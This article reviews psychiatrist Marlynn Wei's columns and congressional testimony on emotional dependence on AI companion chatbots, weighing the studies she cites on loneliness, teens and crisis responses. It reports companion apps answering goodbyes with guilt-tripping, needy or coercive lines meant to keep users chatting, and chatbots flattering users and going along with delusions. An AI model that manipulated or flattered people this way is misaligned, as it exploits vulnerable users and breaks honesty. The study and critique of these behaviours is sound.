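# Marlynn Wei on emotional dependence and attachment to AI companion chatbots

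## Wei's columns before November 2025: AI companions and emotional manipulation

AI companions are chatbots that companies build for emotional connection, social interaction or simulated romance. Some, like Replika, give each user a single customizable companion, while others, like Character.AI, offer millions of user-made characters. Scientific American reported that more than half a billion people have downloaded products such as Replika and Xiaoice. The companies report tens of millions of monthly users. People also turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for company. Psychologists haven't settled whether the bonds users form amount to dependence, or when that dependence does harm.

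Marlynn Wei is a psychiatrist and psychotherapist in New York City who writes about these questions for a general audience. Wei has medical and law degrees, and treats adults and professionals with psychodynamic therapy (a talking therapy that explores a patient's relationships and less conscious feelings) and integrative therapy, which combines several methods. Lifestyle Asia's *When Your Best Friend Is A Bot*, which draws on Wei's writing, mentions training at Harvard and Yale. Wei published at least five columns on chatbots in *Psychology Today* between May and October 2025, and testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in November.

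### Three kinds of chatbot

In the written statement for that hearing, *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D*, Wei sorts chatbots by purpose. General-purpose chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity) help with many kinds of tasks. AI companions are meant to create a social or emotional bond, and Wei includes in this group characters that imitate fictional, historical or religious figures, or real people living and dead. Therapy chatbots provide mental health support, though few have been clinically tested.

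This distinction is based on what products are designed for, but users don't keep to it. In *The complications and risks of relationships with AI chatbots*, a PBS News Hour report of October 7, 2025, Sy, Fecteau and Bloom interviewed a married man, under the pseudonym Scott, who had talked for three years to a ChatGPT persona named Serena and considered it his girlfriend. Scott knew that Serena was code on a server, but he said that its words had a real effect and credited them with saving his marriage. He was using a general-purpose chatbot as a companion. Wei acknowledges that many people seek companionship and romance from chatbots not primarily intended for emotional support.

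Wei calls what a companion provides "artificial intimacy", meaning friendship, affection and romance that software simulates through conversation and personalization. In response, users can form a parasocial relationship, which *AI in Psychotherapy* defines as a one-sided bond in which someone who follows a media figure wrongly comes to believe that the two of them are close. The standard example is a viewer's fondness for a television presenter who doesn't know the viewer exists. Although only the user feels the bond with a chatbot, Wei stresses that it can seem mutual. This is presumably because a chatbot, unlike the presenter, replies to what the user has just written.

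Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with, praise and validate their users, is largely a by-product of training that rewards the answers people prefer. Wei cites a 2025 preprint by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which models affirmed users 50% more than humans would, even in scenarios that most people view as manipulative or deceptive. The preprint provides evidence about agreement, and Wei's link from agreement to attachment is a clinical inference. Wei makes this link most plainly in the PBS interview, telling Sy and colleagues that a chatbot which is always available and agreeable makes for "a really different experience than dealing with real people".

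### The columns, May to October 2025

This section uses the footnotes to Wei's testimony to date the columns and to match each one to a claim in the statement.

"Can AI Be Your Therapist? New Research Reveals Major Risks" came out on May 31. Wei cites it, together with the columns of September 6 and October 20, for a division of chatbot risks into emotional and relational, clinical and safety, and systemic and ethical ones. Emotional dependence belongs to the emotional and relational group, beside sycophancy, worsening loneliness and manipulation. A chatbot's failure to recognize a suicidal user belongs to the clinical group. So Wei treats attachment as a hazard in its own right, one that could arise even with a chatbot that handled every crisis correctly. (One footnote covers all three columns, so it does not settle in which of them Wei first drew the scheme up.)

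Wei first brought romance into the argument, though in an extreme form, in "The Emerging Problem of 'AI Psychosis'" on July 21. The column is about people who lose touch with reality while using chatbots. Wei observed, as Lifestyle Asia recounts, that they tend to fixate on the chatbot as godlike or as a romantic partner. Wei attributed this to sycophancy, saying that general-purpose chatbots are "trained to go along with" false beliefs, including romantic delusions. "Trained" is a little strong, since developers mostly did not set out to produce this behavior, but the mechanism is plausible. On attachment, the column adds the idea that a chatbot's agreement can confirm a user's belief that the bond is mutual. Wei says little there about the much larger number of people who, like Scott, are fond of a chatbot and know what it is.

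"Hidden Mental Health Dangers of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots" followed on September 6, and "The Dark Side of AI Companions: Emotional Manipulation" on September 21. The September 21 column is the most relevant to dependence because it focuses on the product rather than the user's loneliness or credulity. Wei cites it alongside an experimental study of what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. "New Studies Reveal Mental Health Blindspots of AI Chatbots", published on October 20, is the last of the columns Wei cites for the three groups of risk.

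None of the five columns has romance or loneliness as its headline subject, and the testimony cites no earlier Wei column on either. In both the testimony and the PBS report, Wei judges chatbots and companions in general, without naming Replika or Character.AI. Sy names both in the PBS report, and the farewell study gives figures for the two companies.

### The study of manipulative farewells

In the Harvard Business School working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". Users had typed one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment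 on loneliness. In the longest conversations the rate passed 50%. A company that earns money from engagement can use a goodbye to identify users who are about to leave but are still in the conversation. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas called this a moment that such a company is "tempted to leverage".

The researchers then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They collected 200 farewells from each, 1,200 in all. The abstract calls these "real farewells". The apps were real, but OpenAI's model GPT-4o played the user, under instructions to chat naturally and ask follow-up questions. After four exchanges the researchers sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. Each conversation started afresh, with a new profile on Replika and a randomly chosen popular character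 on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI.

Two of the authors read the replies, drew up six categories of manipulation from what they found, and coded every reply by hand. They agreed almost perfectly (reliability between 0.91 and 1 for each app). The share of manipulative replies was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. Flourish had none. The headline figure of 37.4% is the average of the five apps without Flourish; with it the figure drops to about 31%. (The paper's closing discussion puts the share at "nearly half", which its own counts do not support.)

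High agreement between coders shows that they applied the categories consistently, but not that every reply in a category is manipulative. The most common category by a clear margin was "premature exit", which included replies like "You're leaving already?" The simulated user had left after four messages, in the middle of a conversation it had been keeping going with questions, so a human friend might well have answered the same way. An innocent reading is much less plausible when the companion "grabs" the user by the arm or says "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

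De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such lines work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye message as instructed. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. Participants could end the conversation at once or continue for up to ten more minutes. They did not know that staying longer would earn them a small bonus.

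| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Mean seconds stayed | Mean messages sent | Mean words written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | n/a | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Premature exit (guilt at leaving early) | 34.2% | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect (neediness) | 21.1% | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 19.8% | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
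| Fear of missing out | 15.5% | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13.4% | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies fell into two categories.)

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The well-known factor of 14 applies only to the number of messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out line, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Participants sent 3.60 messages after that line, against 0.23 in the control group, an increase of more than 14 times the control figure. After the needy line, the increase in messages was about three times the control figure, and participants stayed 26 seconds longer than the control group.

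Participants also rated their feelings just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity accounted for part of the extra time, messages and words after the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger accounted for part of the extra messages and words under all five tactics but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase, though several of the lines look designed to produce guilt. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75.4% of the participants had restated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. For example, one participant answered the line about being grabbed by the arm by offering to come back after eight in the evening.

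### Five apps out of six

Wei summarizes all this for Congress in one sentence, stating that five out of six AI companions use emotionally manipulative tactics when users try to end conversations. That count is correct. A footnote adds that the tactics raised engagement by 14 times, and that curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, drove the increase. The footnote is right about enjoyment, but it should say "up to 14 times", because the other four tactics raised engagement far less.

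The "five out of six" figure includes any app that sent manipulative replies, whether they made up 13.5% of its replies, as at Chai, or 59%, as at PolyBuzz, so it doesn't show how often any one user encounters manipulation. It also slightly understates how widespread the practice is among popular companions, because all five mass-market apps did it. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. De Freitas and colleagues included it as a contrast and expected to find no manipulation.

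If users say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, then a user would get one in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. In very long conversations, more than half of which contain a goodbye, the rate would be closer to one in five. These estimates give only an order of magnitude, because the goodbye rates come from Cleverbot, Flourish and a laboratory chatbot rather than from the five apps. They suggest that the heaviest users, the ones Wei worries about, encounter the tactics most often.

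Staying in a conversation is also different from emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for comfort or closeness in a way that is hard to give up. The participants were paid and didn't know Jessie beforehand, and most of those who stayed were trying to leave. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues take this as a warning that the tactic doesn't require a deep bond, and De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that nobody should feel immune. That is a fair reading, but it also means the effect isn't evidence of a bond, since curiosity and manners can produce it without one.

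A last experiment suggests that some of the tactics may not create dependence. The researchers showed 1,137 people a short exchange from a fictional companion app and asked, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the needy line and 74 after the coercive one. It was 43 after the fear-of-missing-out line, no different from neutral. Wei writes that companions "can simulate patterns of unhealthy attachment", which describes the needy and coercive lines well, but in those lines the chatbot acts dependent, and people who read them tended to want to stop using the app. If any of the tactics builds a habit, it is most likely the fear-of-missing-out line, since it holds people longest and annoys them least. That tactic appeared in roughly 6% of the five apps' replies in the audit.

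Whether it does build a habit is unknown. The farewell experiments measured minutes in a single chat, and De Freitas and colleagues leave to later work the effects of repeated exposure, the effects on people already attached to a companion, and the origin of the lines, which developers may have written on purpose or which may have emerged from training. Sy and colleagues paraphrase Wei as saying that emotional reliance on chatbots can resemble an addiction, though the comparison isn't in Wei's quoted words. More than a year later, Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reported on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accepted that the bonds can mean a great deal to people, but judged that the studies did not show either true psychological attachment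 or a distinct behavioral addiction. The review doesn't refute Wei, but it leaves "addiction" as an analogy.

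## November 2025: Wei's testimony on loneliness, dependence and when use becomes harmful

On November 18, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the risks and benefits of AI chatbots. The three witnesses, who testified under oath, were Wei; John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center; and Jennifer King, who studies data privacy at Stanford. According to Scripps News' *Lawmakers press tech and health experts on AI safety and data privacy*, lawmakers mostly asked detailed questions and seemed open to concrete proposals. Rev's transcript, *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, shows that many of those questions were about suicide, children and privacy. Wei's argument about attachment appears in a few paragraphs of the written statement, a short opening speech and a handful of answers.

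### How attachment forms, according to Wei

Wei argues that chatbots create an illusion of empathy because they mirror a user's language and tone, tailor their replies and can refer back to past conversations. They are also always available and rarely disagree. Users come to see the chatbot as human-like and grow attached to it, which Wei thinks happens especially to vulnerable people with few social supports. According to Wei, the chatbot's company eases loneliness at first, but if use becomes heavy, the loneliness gets worse and the user withdraws from other people. In the Rev transcript, Wei uses the term "social substitution" for this pattern, in which users become attached to the chatbot and then withdraw from family and friends. Wei was not sure how often it happens.

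The opening speech included one example, a woman in her early twenties who had told Wei that ChatGPT understood her better than her friends did. She spent hours talking to it over the next few weeks and felt comforted, until she realized that it could not offer the depth of a human connection. The story shows how quickly someone can warm to a general-purpose chatbot. It is a weaker example of dependence, since she seems to have recognized the chatbot's limits on her own within weeks.

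Wei cites an exploratory study by Dongmei Hu and colleagues and a randomized trial to support the claim that people with few supports are the most likely to humanize a chatbot and attach to it. The trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants who said they wanted company or support at that moment saw Replika as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40), but those who were lonelier at the start did not (0.03). The 31 chatbot users with signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness, low self-esteem or mental health conditions, did not report larger effects on their relationships than the other 47. So the trial supports the idea that wanting connection leads people to humanize a chatbot, but not that lonely or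 vulnerable people are more affected by it.

Guingrich and Graziano also found no sign that Replika was especially hard to give up. Of the people who answered a survey four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group had gone on using it after the trial, while 62% of the other group had gone on playing the word games. (The researchers had paid people to use an app they hadn't chosen, so the participants are probably a poor guide to people who go looking for a companion.)

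### Companion apps and loneliness

Wei writes that companions can reduce loneliness initially, but that the benefit "often declines over time". The main support for this is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2024 working paper by De Freitas and co-authors, which Wei describes as showing relief over one week. That result supports the claim about initial relief but can't show what happens over months.

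Wei also cites a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, in which 3% of students who used Replika said it had helped stop their suicidal thoughts. If the students are right, that is a very important benefit, but the finding relies on self-reports and doesn't show how loneliness changes with continued use.

The Replika trial tests the loneliness claim more directly, though Wei cites it only on attachment. Over the 21 days, Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between the chatbot group and the word-game group in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their relationships and daily lives. This is the kind of study Torous asked for at the hearing, one that compares chatbots with another digital activity. Participants who saw Replika as more human-like also rated it as more helpful to their relationships, which is awkward for Wei. The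 null result is limited because ten minutes a day isn't the heavy use Wei warns about, and an analysis of only 78 people in the chatbot group and 77 in the other could easily have missed a small effect.

On harmful use, Wei relies on *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the app. Those who named companionship had lower well-being, and the gap was wider among people who used the app intensively or disclosed a lot to it.

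Wei reports these findings correctly, except for describing them as being about "emotional attachment", when the researchers looked at the slightly different matter of what people used the chatbot for. Wei also says that the link with low well-being is stronger for people with fewer human supports. The revised paper, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, found no evidence of that. (Wei was citing the preprint of June 2025, so the mismatch may come from the revision.) Use for companionship went with lower well-being, but heavier use in general went with *higher* well-being, a finding that Wei leaves out and that complicates any warning about overuse. A single survey also can't show whether companionship use or low well-being came first, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion.

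Most of the same team later surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, more for companionship or with more self-disclosure spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This is the pattern Wei described to Congress, and the study covers a much longer period than the trials. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use, so here too it is unclear which came first. The result is also less certain because nearly 63% of the original participants did not return.

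Of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up, 108, about a quarter, had stopped using the chatbots. Intensive users were more likely to have kept going, but people who had named companionship as their main use at the start were no more likely to have done so than the others. This suggests that companionship by itself may not make a chatbot hard to give up.

### ChatGPT and loneliness

Wei's evidence that overuse "is linked to worsened loneliness and social withdrawal" comes from a trial of ChatGPT, not companion apps. Wei cites a 2025 preprint by Jason Phang and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, for the results. The trial was part of a larger project by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The researchers asked 981 people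 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

Participants who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month slightly lonelier, socialized less and scored higher on emotional dependence, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting score. This is a correlation, because the trial randomized something else and let participants decide how much to use ChatGPT. Someone whose month is going badly might well talk to ChatGPT more and also feel lonelier by the end.

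Wei summarizes the study as finding that voice chat initially reduced loneliness but that the advantage shrank with heavier use. This wording follows the researchers' abstract, but it is easy to misread as describing change over time. Fang and colleagues were comparing different people, and found that voice had an advantage over text among light users but not among heavy users. They did not find that the same person felt better at first and worse later. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but because the study had no group that went without a chatbot, the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

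Participants also averaged only a little over five minutes of use a day. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, while the woman in Wei's example talked to ChatGPT for hours.

The random assignments produced some results that don't fit Wei's account well. People whom the researchers told to discuss personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people who could choose, but *less* emotionally dependent. The expressive voice also went with less dependence than plain text. If attachment grew simply out of emotional talk and a human-like manner, both of these results on dependence should have gone the other way. (The researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assignments themselves affected, so these comparisons aren't purely experimental.)

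A stronger trial appeared a year after the hearing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the main sites with a browser extension. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial ended. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Participants knew how long they had to give up AI and may have guessed what the researchers expected. More of the one-day group also dropped out (26% against 14%). Still, the trial is randomized evidence that ordinary use of ChatGPT makes people a little lonelier, which Wei did not have in 2025.

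The study by Zhao and colleagues supports Wei's conclusion better than it supports the explanation. 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some people who gave up ChatGPT asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. ChatGPT seems to have replaced small everyday contacts, which can happen without attachment to it. The effect did not depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day, but it was larger for people who had had their accounts longer.

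### The warning signs

Representative Diana Harshbarger asked Wei what parents and educators should look for in a child who seems too involved with a chatbot. According to the Rev transcript, Wei named trouble ending conversations, long conversations that interrupt sleep or schoolwork, and withdrawal from parents or real-life friends. This was the closest Wei came at the hearing to saying when use becomes harmful. Apart from schoolwork, the signs could also apply to adults, and Wei's written statement lists difficulty disengaging as something to track among users in general.

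Wei gave no limit in hours for chatbot use. When Representative Weber asked how long the witnesses spent with chatbots, Wei answered that it might be a few minutes every few hours, for research and not for emotional support. This suggests that Wei considers purpose more important than time. The studies give little reason to set a specific limit. Fang and colleagues found that outcomes worsened as daily use increased but reported no threshold, and in the deactivation trial daily use made no difference to the effect.

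Purpose also matters more than the type of product. Wei considers companion chatbots riskier for dependence, withdrawal and blurred reality, but adds that immersive use of a general-purpose chatbot, in which the user treats it as a person, raises the same risks. Confiding in ChatGPT for an hour might count as immersive use, though drafting emails with it presumably would not.

Parents can observe these signs without reading the chats, but they can't tell from the signs alone whether the chatbot is the cause. People with depression also lose sleep and friends. The app may be partly responsible when someone has trouble ending a conversation, since some companions send manipulative replies when users say goodbye.

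Torous treated addiction as the point where chatbot use becomes harmful. When Representative Tonko asked about addictive patterns at the hearing, Torous answered that there was "clear evidence" that some people become addicted to chatbots, and that they neglect responsibilities, family, school and work. Torous gave the examples of people who sleep badly or can't keep a job. This went further than the 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which left addiction unproven, and further than Torous's own submitted statement. *Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI* does not mention addiction, and lists young people's parasocial relationships with AI among the less visible harms that researchers still need to study.

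The two psychiatrists hold similar views. Wei also calls parasocial relationships and immersive use potentially "addictive", though only in passing and without a definition, and both mention sleep, school and family. Torous looks for damage to a person's obligations, while Wei's signs would also cover someone who does their job well but has stopped seeing friends. Wei's signs are the better test for emotional dependence, since a person could rely on a chatbot for closeness for years without missing work, but they will probably also produce more false alarms. Scott, the married man with the ChatGPT girlfriend, would not clearly fail either test.

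### Boundaries, company reports and disclosures

Wei's main remedy for dependence is better design. Wei says chatbots should model healthy relationships, including boundaries, and companies should remove features that prolong conversations in unhealthy ways. Wei cites no study testing whether such a design reduces dependence. Part of it is feasible, since Flourish did not use manipulative farewells. Users may not welcome the rest. King told the subcommittee that many users objected when OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT less sycophantic in its move to GPT-5.

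Wei also wants more information from companies. The proposed metrics include the rates of users who:

- report emotional distress or dependence
- show parasocial attachment or immersive use
- have prolonged periods of emotional use, or signs of difficulty disengaging

The figures companies had published by then counted conversations or messages rather than users. Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for emotional or psychological needs, and OpenAI reported that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Wei cautions that such figures may not capture all mental health use. They also don't show whether emotional use is spread thinly across everyone or concentrated in a few people who talk for hours. Those few people matter most for dependence, so it makes sense to ask for the share of users affected.

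Wei sets no threshold for counting use as prolonged or a user as attached, so companies would set their own, and their numbers might not be comparable. They could start with the emotional dependence questionnaire that Fang and colleagues used, which scores people from 1 to 5. Companies would have to survey their users to apply it, because its questions are about how people feel when they are separated from the chatbot.

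In the written statement, Wei recommends plain reminders, at the relevant moment, that the chatbot is an AI, but acknowledges that there is "little to no research" to suggest that disclosures reduce emotional dependence or overuse. Others at the hearing were more hopeful. Representative Erin Houchin was preparing a bill to ensure that people always know when they are talking to a chatbot, and Torous thought that even a crude permanent label was worth having until something better was available. King, who has studied disclosures, was closer to Wei and warned that people don't notice them, don't read them or don't take them to heart.

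Wei's doubt is reasonable because a disclosure corrects a mistaken belief, and many attached users already know what they are talking to. The woman in her twenties knew she was talking to ChatGPT. The people in the trial by Guingrich and Graziano knew that Replika was a chatbot, and those who most wanted company still tended to see it as more human-like. Some participants in the other group even attributed mental states to the word games.

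## Teenagers and AI companions: Wei's evidence and proposed safeguards, 2025 to 2026

In the written statement, Wei lists children and teenagers among those at greatest mental health risk from chatbots, along with people who have few social supports or complex mental health needs. She explained why at the hearing, in separate answers to different representatives.

### Why Wei thinks teenagers are at greater risk

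Wei told the subcommittee's chairman, Representative Joyce, that 13- and 14-year-olds tend to trust AI too much compared with older teens, and may be easier to influence because they don't realize its limitations. The evidence is a survey for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, reported that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted the information or advice of AI companions, against 20% of those aged 15 to 17. That is a modest gap, and trusting a chatbot's advice is some way from being attached to it. (Wei also writes that 23% of the teens who trust companions trust them "completely". In fact 23% of *all* the teens trusted them either "quite a bit" or "completely".)

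Wei added that teenagers often start using chatbots for homework or other practical purposes, "and then it can shift". Representative Guthrie had already described a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot that began with schoolwork. Megan Ice, a psychologist at the Child Mind Institute, a children's mental health nonprofit, describes the same progression in less extreme cases. She says teenagers ask "Chat" what to do about trouble with a friend and "can come to depend on it". RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that the share of young people asking chatbots for mental health advice rose in one year from about one in eight to about one in five. None of these sources tracks the same teenagers over time, so they can't show how many of those who start with homework go on to use a chatbot for comfort.

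Wei's broadest objection is that a chatbot offers "a frictionless relationship" that lacks the moral guidance and complexity of human relationships. A friend can be bored, busy or angry, and a teenager has to learn how to respond. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, similarly argues in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) that teenagers learn how to have relationships through emotionally charged contact with friends, partners and family, and that they need these "building blocks" later.

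Despite Wei's concerns, chatbots can probably teach some social skills. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of the teenagers who had used companions said they had applied a social skill practiced there in real life, most often starting a conversation. Wei's own statement cites a randomized trial of 30 autistic adolescents and adults in which a specialized chatbot helped participants respond with more empathy. Neither result shows whether long hours with an agreeable companion make a teenager less willing to put up with real friends, which is closer to what Wei fears.

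When Representative Harshbarger asked about the long-term psychological effects on adolescents, Wei answered, "Unfortunately, we don't know," according to the Rev transcript. Torous could only extrapolate from research on screen time, which had found changes in attention, memory and social relationships.

### How many teenagers use companions, and how much

Wei cites the Common Sense Media survey's finding that 72% of American teenagers have tried an AI companion. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. About two thirds came from a randomly recruited panel and the rest from an opt-in panel. Robb and Mann told the teenagers that companions are digital friends or characters that are always available to chat, in conversations meant to feel personal. The definition named Character.AI and Replika, and also included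 ChatGPT or Claude when used as companions. It excluded tools that just answer questions, such as homework helpers.

This is broader than Wei's category of AI companions, and it may also have confused some teens. Robb told Education Week (2025) that the figure was so high that he wondered whether some had counted ordinary chatbots, though he still thought the true number was large.

Trying an AI companion once is not dependence, but the survey also measured how often teens used them: 52% of all the teens surveyed did so at least a few times a month, and 13% did so every day. When Robb and Mann asked how teens used or viewed companions, allowing more than one answer, 46% chose "a tool or program", 9% chose a friend or best friend, and 8% chose romantic or flirtatious interactions.

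The survey's question about time with friends comes closest to measuring Wei's idea of social substitution. Among the 758 teens who had used a companion, 80% spent more time with their friends than with it, 13% spent about equal time and 6% (roughly 45 teenagers, or 4% of everyone surveyed) spent more time with the companion. A teenager who had few friends to begin with would also report spending more time with the companion, and "friends" here included friends online. Robb and Mann don't report on lost sleep or trouble ending conversations, two of the warning signs Wei gave Congress, so we can't tell from the survey how many teenagers are dependent.

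Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes a 2026 study of more than 300 Reddit posts in which self-described teenagers discussed companion chatbots. Some feared that their attachment was unhealthy and was affecting their lives offline. The posts are good evidence that the problem exists, but they can't reliably show how common it is because they come only from people who chose to write about it.

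Wei also reports that one in three teens found conversations with companions as satisfying as those with real-life friends, or more so. The figure is 31%, made up of 21% who found them about equally satisfying and 10% who found the companion more satisfying. At the hearing, Representative Schrier said that a third of chatbot users found these conversations more satisfying than real ones, which is about three times the 10% found among the teens surveyed. But Robb and Mann asked all the teens, including the 28% who had never used a companion. If all of the 31% were users, they would make up about 43% of users.

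Two of Wei's figures refer only to teenage users. Of these users, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, though more than half of that group had felt this only once or twice. Another figure shows that 33% of users had discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person, including 4% who did so frequently. This second figure is more relevant to dependence, and to what happens when the serious matter is an emergency.

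### How chatbots respond to teenagers in a crisis

Wei's starkest numbers come from *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash et al., 2025), a study in JAMA Network Open. The researchers tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 of them AI companions and 10 general-purpose. One researcher posed as a teenager with each chatbot in three scenarios (suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use), for a total of 75 conversations. Two pediatricians then rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot was which.

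| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | AI companions | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 22% | 83% |
| Recognized that the teenager needed further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| Got the top rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |

Wei quotes the first three rows correctly but calls the scenarios mental health emergencies, which is a bit narrow because one was a sexual assault. Wei leaves out the last row, perhaps the most surprising, which shows that chatbots sold for emotional connection came across as much less empathetic than those sold for general tasks.

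The differences across the 75 conversations are too large to be due to chance, but Brewster and colleagues held only one conversation per scenario with each chatbot. Torous pointed out at the hearing that the same chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. He also said that safeguards tend to weaken in conversations lasting days or weeks. If so, the test may make both kinds of chatbot look safer than they are for attached users, who have the longest conversations.

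The results are also from the first half of 2025. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, finds that newer chatbots respond much better when a simulated teenager says outright that they want to die, but it also reports serious gaps. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a chatbot gave a fictional 13-year-old harmful answers 44% of the time. Wei notes that those tests predate the parental controls OpenAI added in September 2025.

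Brewster and colleagues measured crisis response, and their study doesn't show that companions make teenagers attached. Wei worries about attachment and poor crisis response together because each makes the other worse. A teenager who relies on a companion is more likely to take a crisis to it and less likely to have told a parent or friend who could step in, while companions are the kind of chatbot least likely to refer them to anyone else. This is plausible, though it applies to fewer teenagers than the table might suggest. The general-purpose chatbots in the study had a median of 152 million visits a month and the companions 1.8 million, so most teenagers who turn to a chatbot in a crisis probably use one of the better ones.

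### Friend-like and plain-spoken chatbots

A month after Wei called for chatbots with healthier boundaries and doubted the value of disclosures, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested measures similar to both on young teenagers in *I am here for you*. They recruited 284 American pairs of a parent and a child aged 11 to 15. Each read two short conversations, generated with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, about a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project.

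Both chatbots were kind and encouraged the student to speak to the group. The friend-like one spoke in the first person, said it cared, and promised to be there at any time. The plain one said AI doesn't experience feelings and talked about what many students go through.

Among teenagers who expressed a view, 67% preferred the friend-like chatbot, 14% preferred the plain one and 19% liked them equally. Parents also preferred the friend-like chatbot for their child, but by a smaller margin (53% to 29%). The teenagers rated the friend-like chatbot as more human-like, more trustworthy and, above all, emotionally closer (3.6 against 2.8 on a five-point scale).

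It is unclear whether teenagers found the two styles similarly helpful, as Kim and colleagues conclude. If they did, companies could remove the friendliness without making chatbots seem less helpful. But the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than the one the researchers count as significant for trust. Their conclusion seems to depend on how they adjusted for the teenagers' other characteristics.

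The teenagers who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. These differences were fairly large, at around half a standard deviation, but the comparison is shaky because only about 35 teenagers preferred the plain chatbot. The two groups' depression scores did not differ significantly. The findings fit Wei's view that people with less support are more easily drawn in. The friend-like group's average anxiety was close to the national norm, but its average stress was more than half a standard deviation above the norm.

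The study gives Wei's design proposal some support, because a change of wording alone made a chatbot feel less close. But the participants only read the conversations, and nobody had time to become dependent on anything. Nor does it settle Wei's question about disclosures, since the plain chatbot differed in tone as well as in saying what it was. (It also referred to itself as "it", which might put anyone off.)

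### Wei's safeguards

At the hearing, Wei proposed several protections for minors. Chatbots should refuse by default to discuss suicide methods, and parents should have controls that let them see what is going on. A user in danger should at least have quick, easy access to a crisis line, and Wei mentioned the argument that the highest-risk cases should go to a human without waiting for the user to click. Parents should also be able to look up an independent rating of the chatbot their child uses.

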